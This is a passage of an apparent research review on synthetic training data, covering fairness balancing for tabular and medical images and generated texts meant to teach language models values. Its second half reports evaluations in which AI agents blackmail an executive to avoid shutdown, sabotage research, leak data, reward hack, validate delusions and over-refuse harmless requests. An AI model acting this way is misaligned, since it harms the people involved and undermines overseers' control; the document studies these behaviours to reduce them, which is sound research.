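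Balancing the sizes of the groups, but not the labels inside them, does not equalise the rates of positive predictions (demographic parity). If both groups in the loan data were the same size, their repayment rates would still be 50% and 20%. Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026), in *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, generate table rows with equal numbers from each group and argue that this does produce demographic parity. In their tests on three datasets, however, the lower group's rate of positive predictions averaged 70% of the higher group's. That was 47% better than an earlier fair generator, but AUC (the chance, in percent, that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative) was about 15 points lower.

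### Medical images

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues tested whether generated training images help classifiers on patients from hospitals or countries that had supplied no labelled training images. They trained diffusion models on labelled images and, for two of the three tasks, also on unlabelled images, which are easier to collect. Each diffusion model took a diagnosis as input, and some also took an attribute such as the patient's sex. The researchers generated equal numbers of images for each group but kept every disease as common as in the real data. They then trained a classifier on the real and generated images together.

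| Images | Test set | Change in performance | Change in the gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue | An unseen hospital | Accuracy up 7.7 points | Not measured |
| Chest X-rays | A separate American collection | AUC up 5.2% | 44.6% smaller |
| Skin photographs | Patients in Australia | High-risk conditions found 63.5% more often | 7.5 times smaller |

The skin result comes from a deliberately skewed training set, with at most 100 labelled images from the rarer sex. In patients like those in the training data, the classifier found 27.3% more of the high-risk conditions. Repeating the real images of the rarer sex during training narrowed the gap only slightly.

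Balancing was probably not the only cause of the large gain on the Australian test set. The skin generator had trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source, so it had learned what those photographs look like. The sex that was rare in training was also the more common one in that test set, so any improvement for that group had a larger effect on the overall result. The X-ray generator was trained without images from its outside test set, so its result is better evidence that the method works on data from new sources.

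Testing models on data from other sources matters because fairness often does not carry over to new data. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) examined classifiers that use signs of a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Removing the shortcuts made the classifiers fairer on data like their training data, but not on data from other sources.

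How a trainer combines real and generated images also makes a large difference. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest CT scans. They generated 2,000 scans for each of 20 combinations of sex, age group and diagnosis. They scored the classifiers on each of ten groups defined by sex and age, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

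| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real scans | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real scans, balanced | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 generated scans, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 generated scans, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Mixing the generated scans with only 500 real ones made the classifier worse, because the peculiarities of the generated scans outweighed the real data. Averaged over the groups, a classifier trained on the mixture beat one trained on all the real scans only once the mixture contained about 20,000 real scans. Training on generated scans first and real ones afterwards avoided this drop in performance. Scores were about 0.12 lower when the generated scans had the same uneven proportions as the real data than when they were balanced.

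The paper describes the last row as matching the full dataset with a hundredth of the real scans, but the generator was trained on 62,829 other real scans. The classifiers' test scans also appear to come from that set. If so, the generated scans could have given the classifiers information about the test patients, and the scores are probably too high.

*FairGen* (2026) adds a reward for medical images that match physicians' preferences and a penalty that stops the larger groups from dominating. It reports less demographic bias with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. The method also reweights the classifier's training data, so the reduction in bias may not come from the generated images alone.

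### When a group is almost absent

Methods that only reweight real examples have little to work with when a cell is nearly empty. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, compared them with generated images in that situation. They used three datasets:

- Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land.
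- CelebA, in which most blond people are women.
- UTKFace, a set of faces in which the researchers made most females adults and most males children. The classifier has to predict gender.

They then raised the bias ratio to 0.999, so that 99.9% of the training pictures belonged to the common combinations.

The simplest generator was Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, with a prompt such as "photo of a male person with blond hair". Three other generators were versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the training pictures in different ways. LoRA adjusts a small number of added parameters. DreamBooth teaches the model a new word that stands for the pictures in one group. Clustered DreamBooth first sorts each group into clusters of similar-looking pictures and trains a separate model for each.

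The fine-tuned models had few pictures of blond men to learn from, so they generated new ones using what they had learned from pictures of blond women. The researchers scored the generated pictures with CLIP, an image-and-text model, and kept the best 75%. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated pictures per group, then retrained only its last layer on the biased real data. This lets the classifier adjust to real pictures without relearning the bias in its earlier layers.

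The table gives worst-group accuracy at the 0.999 ratio. Group-DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, lowers the loss on the worst group. Neither Group-DRO nor SELF uses generated images.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.0% | 31.7% | 31.0% |
| Group-DRO | 23.5% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| SELF | 25.5% | 45.6% | 0.6% |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 69.9% | 77.1% | 67.8% |
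| LoRA | 61.5% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 82.4% | 78.8% | 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.2% | 81.8% | 60.5% |

With the stronger bias, every method that used a generator beat every method that didn't by at least 27 percentage points. With the original, milder bias, Group-DRO was ahead on all three datasets, scoring 91.4%, 88.9% and 81.6% against 88.1%, 84.1% and 76.0% for Clustered DreamBooth. Generated pictures therefore seem most useful when very few real ones are available.

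The comparison also gives the generators an advantage that has little to do with balancing. Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of pictures that surely included blond men, while Group-DRO had only the handful in the biased dataset. The two approaches can also be combined, and training on generated pictures before applying Group-DRO to the real ones raised Group-DRO's worst-group accuracy to 81.8% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA.

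On UTKFace, all three fine-tuned generators did worse than the one without fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on boys were used to generate girls, and models fine-tuned on women to generate men. Many of the images were irrelevant or unlike the dataset. Fine-tuning had made the generators better at imitating the common groups, but that is of little use if they can't then change the gender.

### Generators that lack the same groups

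The generator usually learns from the same dataset whose gaps it is supposed to fill. Suppose 20% of the positives in group B have some feature, and the generator is trained on 25 of these positives. The share with that feature in a random sample of 25 has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/25) = 0.08, so the generator could easily learn a share of 12% or 28% instead. Generating 10,000 examples would reduce the sampling noise around that wrong figure, but it would add no information about the real group.

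*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons why a generator may represent one group worse than another. A group's features may depend on each other in ways too complex for the generator to express. Noise added to protect privacy may also obscure a small group's data more than a large group's. Training a separate generator for each group helps with complexity, but each generator then has fewer examples to learn from, so the smallest groups can be represented even worse.

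The groups can be very small even in large medical collections. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) reports only 47 to 92 training images for each of the rarest combinations of age, sex and race in a well-known set of chest X-rays, and none for some combinations that also included a rare disease. Reweighting cannot help a group that has no examples. A generator that produces inaccurate images of such a group may be worse than one that leaves the group out, because the classifier then learns from those inaccuracies.

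The generator CompDiff learns separate representations of age, sex and race and combines them. It can therefore generate images of Asian women over 80 using what it learned from other Asian patients, other women and other people over 80. To test this, the researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time. For all 16, CompDiff's images were closer to real ones than those of two other generators, as measured by a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance for medical images. Its average advantage over one of the two could be due to chance. Two radiologists who did not know which generator had made each image gave CompDiff's the highest average scores for realism.

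A realistic image may still show the wrong kind of patient. Classifiers recognised the requested race in 94.9% of CompDiff's X-rays, compared with 98.0% and 97.4% for the other two generators, though the differences could be due to chance. For the COVID-19 generator, a classifier recognised the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of scans, where guessing among five groups would give 20%. Classifier error may explain part of this, since age is hard to read from a CT scan, but scans balanced by requested age may be much less balanced by apparent age.

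A pretrained generator brings in outside knowledge, which is probably why plain Stable Diffusion did so well on groups with almost no examples. But it also has biases of its own. When Basu and colleagues prompted it for a waterbird on land, it often generated water anyway, repeating the link they wanted to break. Filtering with CLIP removed some of the bad images and, with the original bias, raised Clustered DreamBooth's worst-group accuracy by about three points on each dataset compared with random selection.

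Experts can check images directly, but this is slow. Ktena and colleagues asked three dermatologists to rate 488 generated skin images each. The dermatologists considered half of the images good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis of those images matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for other dermatologists on real images of the same conditions. The usable images were therefore about as recognisable as real ones, but the classifier may also have trained on many that a dermatologist would reject.

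ACASA validates on real examples, which can catch a bad generator because generated examples that don't help won't narrow the measured gap. But this check also depends on the few real examples in the rare cell. If a group has only ten real positives, one extra error among them lowers its true positive rate by 0.1, far more than the 0.003 improvement that ACASA looks for.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using generated scans for testing as well. In their COVID-19 study, ranking the groups by classifier performance gave the same order on a large generated test set as on a large real one. The generated set also gave more accurate estimates than a small real test set for the rarest groups, though less accurate ones for common groups. But about 72% of the pool they drew the large real test set from had also been used to train the generator, so some agreement was to be expected. A hospital with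 only a few scans from a group could not train its generator that way. Ktena and colleagues advise developers to test on real data, preferably from a different source, and to keep collecting images of the groups they lack.

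## Generated texts that teach a model values

A developer can fill a gap in a dataset of loan applicants by adding the missing kind of person, but nobody can list every situation in which a language model might have to choose between right and wrong. Value-reinforcement data are generated texts meant to teach a model how to behave and why, in the hope that it will also behave well in situations that the texts leave out. They take four main forms:

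- Demonstrations show the model acting well, such as an AI agent that has the chance to sabotage a rival system and leaves it alone.
- Advice dialogues show the model helping a user who faces an ethical dilemma.
- Documents about a constitution, such as made-up blog posts and podcast transcripts, discuss the written principles that the developer wants the model to follow.
- Stories show fictional AI characters behaving well, with narration that gives their reasons.

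Demonstrations and advice dialogues are chats that teach the model what to reply. The documents and stories look like pretraining text, and training on them is called synthetic document fine-tuning. Anthropic's safety filters also start from a written constitution, but the examples generated from it train a separate classifier.

### Origins

The first data of this kind were written by hand. Solaiman and Dennison, then at OpenAI, set out positions on sensitive topics, wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them. One example in their paper, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), is "What makes a person beautiful?" The writer answered that standards differ between people and cultures.

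Researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on answers that expressed a set of intended positions. Raters who did not know which model had written a text found that the trained models kept closer to those positions, and that larger models improved more. Training on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia reduced toxic language less than training on the answers did, so good prose alone does not explain the gain. Some new associations also appeared after training on the answers. For example, the word that the largest model most often used to describe Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual".

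A year later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model to write the training texts. Anthropic had trained this model only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. The researchers had it criticise its answer using one of 16 written principles and then revise the answer. In their example, the model first suggests an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then revises its answer to advise against this as an invasion of privacy. They collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, most of which were also written by a model, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

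For a second round of training, a model used the principles to choose the less harmful answer in each pair, and its choices replaced human judgments of harmfulness. People still judged helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the final model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgments alone. With too much of this training, the model habitually told people who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

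The model was trained on answers that followed the principles, but not on the principles themselves. Some of the answers explained an objection, and the model had to infer anything the answers did not state.

### The blackmail test

*Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 study by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, tests whether a model behaves better if its training data also give reasons. The researchers measured this with fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to do harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario. An AI monitors the email of a company called Summit Bridge, where an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the AI down. It learns from the emails that Johnson is having an affair.

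Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. In two other scenarios, the agent has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the agent takes such an opportunity.

Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was the gap in safety training for agents, but they also considered whether the safety training or training for other skills had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. In a smaller version of the safety training, the misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off, so this training did not cause the behaviour, but it did little to stop it.

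In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. They think the model most likely learned this pattern from science fiction, but they are less certain than The Next Web's headline implies.

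### Good actions and good reasons

The researchers first tried training on situations much like those in the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means. Another model judged the transcripts and kept about 10,000 in which the AI didn't use those means. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them only reduced its average misalignment rate over the three tests from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right action in a very similar situation.

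They then added instructions to the generator's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and deleted these additions before training. The most effective instructions were to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, argue against unjust rules but still respect them, and leave final decisions to people. Training on these transcripts reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

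The AI resists in both sets of transcripts but gives different reasons. In one transcript written without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats weighs safety against speed and adds that it will not sabotage anything. In one written with them, an AI considers altering performance data, concludes that this would be falsifying records, and plans to object openly to the unfair way its performance is measured. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set, so the amount of data does not explain the results.

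Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the content, because the instructions also made the answers more deferential to human decisions.

The researchers also tried filtering transcripts with the preference model, a reward model that Anthropic used in training Claude, but this worked even less well than the prompted judge. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in these scenarios.

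The misalignment rate fell to about 1% when training used about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios instead of about 30 million, but this training did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on material similar to a test can therefore make the test less useful for finding problems.

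### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient data came from conversations in which the model advises a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In these conversations, the model has no tools and no goal of its own to protect.

In one example, staff at a power grid must approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network. Attackers have been exploiting the delay, but the rule exists because an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers. A security architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number because that decision belongs to people who know the grid. It suggests finding out exactly what went wrong the first time, speeding up approval, and allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

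The dialogues came from a six-step process:

1. Divide the constitution into short sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for instance by removing background that a real user would leave out.
5. Generate an answer, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
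6. Show Claude the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Three million tokens of these dialogues worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on the dialogues also did best on the broader assessment.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
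| No additional data | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI resists | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI resists and reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice dialogues, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice dialogues without the improved prompts | 2% |
| Advice dialogues without the rewritten answers | 19% |

The advice dialogues hardly helped without the final rewriting. This is surprising because the generator was instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote the first answers, and similar instructions had worked well for the test-like scenarios. Perhaps a first attempt at advice is often sensible but generic, and the generator applies the principles only when it is given both the draft and the relevant text.

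The researchers generated the texts with Claude Sonnet 4, the same model they were training, so the improvement did not come from a more capable teacher. When given the constitution and a second attempt, the model could already write better answers than it normally gave, and training made it more likely to reason that way without help. The researchers did not use Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 4 because it was more prone to misbehave in these scenarios.

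This training also changed the model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario. In a typical response from before the training, the model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and went ahead with it because being shut down would end the AI's mission. In one example from afterward, the model considered five options, including blackmail and telling management about the affair, and decided to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it through a legitimate process.

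### Documents and stories

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes Claude's intended character in about 30,000 words. Advice dialogues cover it one dilemma at a time, but Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching it as a whole.

To get varied documents about the constitution, the researchers had Claude list about a hundred types of document and divide them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude wrote several documents for each subtype, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote them, and a final check removed those that did not fit the constitution. Some documents were meant to be neutral or critical, as real commentary would be. Claude had to avoid inventing facts about the outside world, because the trained model might learn them as true.

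The researchers also turned each set of documents into chats in which a user asks about the model's values. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. One possible reason is that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, while chats mainly teach it how to use those facts. A chat full of unfamiliar claims might also teach the model to make things up when asked about this subject.

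A pretrained model with the constitution in its prompt wrote the first set of fictional stories. In a later set of about 12,000 stories, characters showed good "mental health" by setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios. Adding the later set to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misaligned actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes were necessary or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

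A large set of constitution documents with many such stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is hard to compare with the apparently much stronger effect of the advice dialogues because the two results had different starting points. The advice dialogues were used to train Claude Sonnet 4, a finished model with a 22% average over three tests. The documents were used to train a pretrained model that otherwise received only a small amount of general chat training, and its 65% rate was for blackmail alone. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens, over a hundred times as much text as the advice dialogues.

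A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the trained models that recalled it better also tended to answer open questions better and blackmail less. They take this as a sign that the models learned some of the content. However, the models were trained on different numbers of documents, and training on more documents could improve recall and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. In another setting, Jose and Stastny (2026) report a clearer split in *Shallow Beliefs*, where documents changed the opinions a model expressed but did not have the intended effect on what it learned from later training.

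### Effects after reinforcement learning

Anthropic's models go through a long period of reinforcement learning after these stages, which could undo the gains. The researchers further trained four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on constitution documents, with rewards for harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better behaved remained so throughout. But rewards for harmlessness encourage the same behaviour as the documents, so this is an easy test of whether the effect lasts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of similar documents tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

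A simple change to the reinforcement learning also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises, without changing the users' requests. The models improved slightly faster on the three tests, even though the tools were of no use for the task. This fits the explanation that the old safety training covered too few kinds of situation.

According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in this test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weak evidence of good values, because Anthropic trained both on similar scenarios. The later models had no such training, so their scores are stronger evidence, though Anthropic changed much else about their training at the same time. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026)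 describes an outside test in which researchers split the constitution into 205 rules. Newer models trained on the constitution broke these rules much less often than older models did, but other changes in training could explain some of that improvement too.

Models that do well on the old scenarios may misbehave in new ones. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that recent models from several companies, including Anthropic, still take unauthorised actions in newly designed simulations.

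### Model spec midtraining

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one motive. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether documents can determine which motive a model learns. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. During midtraining, they trained the model on generated memos, reports and blog posts that discuss the spec, and only afterwards on examples of the behaviour.

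In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs for an assistant with the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained these tastes by a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other by a fondness for American culture. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both identically on chats about cheese.

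The two models ended up with different values. The first preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese chats had not covered any of these subjects.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why this works. Let *v* be the affordability motive, *w* the American one and *D* the cheese chats. Then

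$$\frac{P(v\mid D)}{P(w\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid v)}{P(D\mid w)}\times\frac{P(v)}{P(w)}$$

Both motives predict the same choices of cheese, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Fine-tuning on the chats therefore leaves the ratio of the two motives' probabilities unchanged, but training on the documents beforehand can change that ratio. The chats still matter because they make motives that predict other choices less probable. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the intended values less strongly.

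The formula also suggests that a few contrary examples could overturn a strong starting preference, although fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian reasoning. If an example is ten times as likely under *w* as under *v*, two such examples multiply the odds of *w* by 100, enough to overturn a starting preference of 99 to 1 for *v*. In a similar experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), making 2% of the fine-tuning examples favour a competing motive reduced the share of intended choices from 90% to 13%.

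According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to explicitly present the behaviour as a result of the value. Including both in the same training data was not enough.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on agents that might harm people to protect themselves. In these tests, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could leak data or put an employee in danger to prevent this. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations that followed the spec and involved no tools or long tasks.

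For comparison, the researchers used the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method whose example answers include written-out reasoning about the spec. The table shows average misalignment rates for two Qwen models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning (deliberative alignment) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

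The documents made a large difference for the older model and a smaller one for Qwen3, which had already improved a great deal from the examples with reasoning. Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models first trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. With the most examples, Qwen3 did about equally well with and without the documents because both rates were near zero. A harder test might have found a difference.

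These agent tests also departed from the method's usual order. One of the researchers explained in comments on an online version of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the models had already been trained as assistants before they were trained on the documents. A reader there had argued that the order matters, because a model that already has an identity might learn to play along with the spec instead of taking it as a description of itself. The cheese experiment used the intended order but tested harmless preferences.

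### Rules, reasons and detail

The same method can show which kind of spec works best. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a spec with the same five rules. One had only the rules, a second explained the values behind each rule, and a third divided each rule into many detailed subrules. The last two versions were equally long, and the models for all three versions trained on the same amount of data.

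Adding either explanations or subrules to the rules reduced misaligned actions. Explanations were better at preventing a model from twisting its own safety rules to justify harm, for example by arguing that deleting it would be an irreversible action of the kind its rules are meant to prevent. With only the rules, such arguments appeared 20% of the time for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Explanations cut this to 2% and 0%, and subrules to 12% and 2%.

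### Habits that come with the data

Other developers have since adapted these recipes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains a model first on documents about a constitution's rules and then on answers written with the constitution in view. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a test on Gemini 3 Flash that used a short list of desirable traits instead of a constitution. Training on advice-style chats improved behaviour in all four safety tests, including long conversations in which another model kept applying pressure. Training on documents helped in most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which badly damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits without showing them in conversation.

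Rewriting seemed to be the most important step, as it did at Anthropic, though the team did not test each step separately. It found that a model could produce a better answer by criticising a poor draft and rewriting it from scratch than by answering in one attempt. The team advises developers with little money to save their best model for this stage.

Checking answers one at a time can miss a problem that is visible only across the whole dataset. The DeepMind team generated examples of Gemini asking for clarification when a question was unclear, to train it to do so. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" If nearly every training example calls for a clarifying question, a model can fit the data by always asking one. The team got better results by mixing in ordinary chats. Adding harmless examples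 that resemble harmful ones solves the same problem for safety filters.

The team also built a tool to find such habits before training. A model lists recurring patterns in batches of transcripts, and another pass counts how often each one appears in a larger sample. One common pattern was opening by validating the user's feelings, which the team suspected encouraged Gemini to agree with users who had delusions. Removing the examples with this pattern and retraining reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of answers, but the model was no less likely to confirm a delusion. The safety test alone would therefore not have revealed that the model had picked up this habit from the generated data.

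## How far training on generated value texts generalises

A language model learns from its training text how AIs behave, and it may behave the same way when it acts as an AI itself. If much of the text describes machines that deceive people or resist shutdown, the model could pick up these habits, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Texts about well-behaved AIs should have the opposite effect. Anthropic gave an early demonstration with documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, or get a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Training on such documents could make a model reward hack more or less often.

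This is useful to a developer only if the effect survives later training and extends to situations that the texts do not describe.

### Models raised on different texts about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. The text differed between models only in what it contained about AI.

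To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the AI's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI acts well in a similar situation, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents took the form of news reports, research papers or science fiction, and explained why the AI had not chosen the other action. The textbook questions had no such documents.

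The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight overall preference for good actions. The documents about bad AIs merely removed that preference on the questions they matched. The documents about good AIs had a much larger effect, which extended to the textbook questions. The evidence that good examples help is therefore stronger than the evidence that added bad examples harm, although removing text about AI also lowered the rate of bad choices.

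All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted afterwards to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

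The documents worked almost as well when they were added late in training. Adding 500 million tokens of them at the end of pretraining led to a rate of 15.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on eleven times as much of this material throughout its training. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by two to four points. The models were too small to act as agents, and none had undergone the reinforcement learning that developers use to make reasoning models.

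### The same texts in a reasoning model

OpenAI researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, about 340 million tokens, and the second on the same amount of text about bad AIs. The third skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

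On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The results were different on the chat tests. The model trained on texts about good AIs and the model trained on texts about bad AIs scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs. Both scored at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on neither set of texts.

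The agentic tests checked whether the models would secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that nobody could solve honestly. The three averages did not differ significantly. The model that had read about good AIs did best on some individual tests, such as one about falsifying logs, and worst on another.

OpenAI suggests that training a model on documents about AI failures of either kind makes those failures more salient to it, so it learns good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. This could also explain why, in the earlier study, the model trained on documents about bad AIs ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. If so, a model can improve without learning to predict that it will act like the AIs in the documents.

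### Why the two studies disagree

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | The size of o4-mini |
| Generated text | 500 million to 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with ordinary text | 340 million tokens from the same collection, unmixed |
| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, with some safety examples | Reasoning, mathematics and coding, without safety examples |
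| Answers | Chosen directly | Given after reasoning |
| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, seven chat tests and two sets of agentic tests |

Texts about good AIs helped on the shared questions in both studies. The amount of text probably does not explain why their other results differ, because 500 million tokens produced most of the effect in the smaller model, though a larger model may need more. Reinforcement learning did not simply erase the effect either, because the gap on the shared questions remained afterwards. However, it raised most of the chat scores in all three models, which may have hidden small differences between them.

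The tests are probably the most important difference. The effect shrank as the tests moved further from the documents, and Tice and colleagues had no chat or agentic tests that could have revealed this.

The kind of text may also matter. Kutasov et al. and Li et al. did reduce misbehaviour by agents, using documents that explained a developer's principles for its own model. The documents in OpenAI's experiment are about fictional AIs, such as a monitor called Astra that checks another AI's code, and each covers a single decision. Li et al. also followed their documents with examples of the desired behaviour, whereas OpenAI's later training taught only reasoning skills.

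### Situations that the texts leave out

Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini 3 Flash suggest that texts about a model's own character can affect its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because the four safety tests on which the model improved looked quite different from the advice chats used in training. In the first, the model plays a therapist whose client grows more delusional over many messages. In the second, an agent is under pressure to break a rule to reach its target, and in the third, an agent faces a threat to its autonomy. In the fourth, an auditor tries for five turns to make the model act against a desired trait, changing tactics between turns.

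However, these experiments stopped at fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the gains would survive a long period of reinforcement learning. The generated chats also contained no tool use, and some versions of the model became worse at using tools, which can look like good behaviour. For example, an agent that can no longer send emails cannot leak anything by email, and it may invent a reason for not trying.

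Training on generated text could also change a model for reasons unrelated to the values in the text. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested for this in *Constitutional Adapters* by comparing two collections of advice chats and stories, each about 45 million tokens and written by Claude Opus 5. One followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The other, the control, followed an invented handbook on careful work that contained no moral values. They used each collection to train a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for a Qwen model with four billion parameters. Neither collection contained harmful requests or jailbreaks.

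The handbook adapter made the model easier to attack, but the constitution adapter made it more resistant, raising the share of successful defences against attacks spread over several messages by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter, which removes the changes they share, doubled that gain to about 30 points. With or without the subtraction, the constitution adapter also almost stopped the model from leaking embarrassing information in a simulated email task. The subtracted version made the model refuse harmless requests 10 to 18 points more often and made it somewhat worse at coding and tool use.

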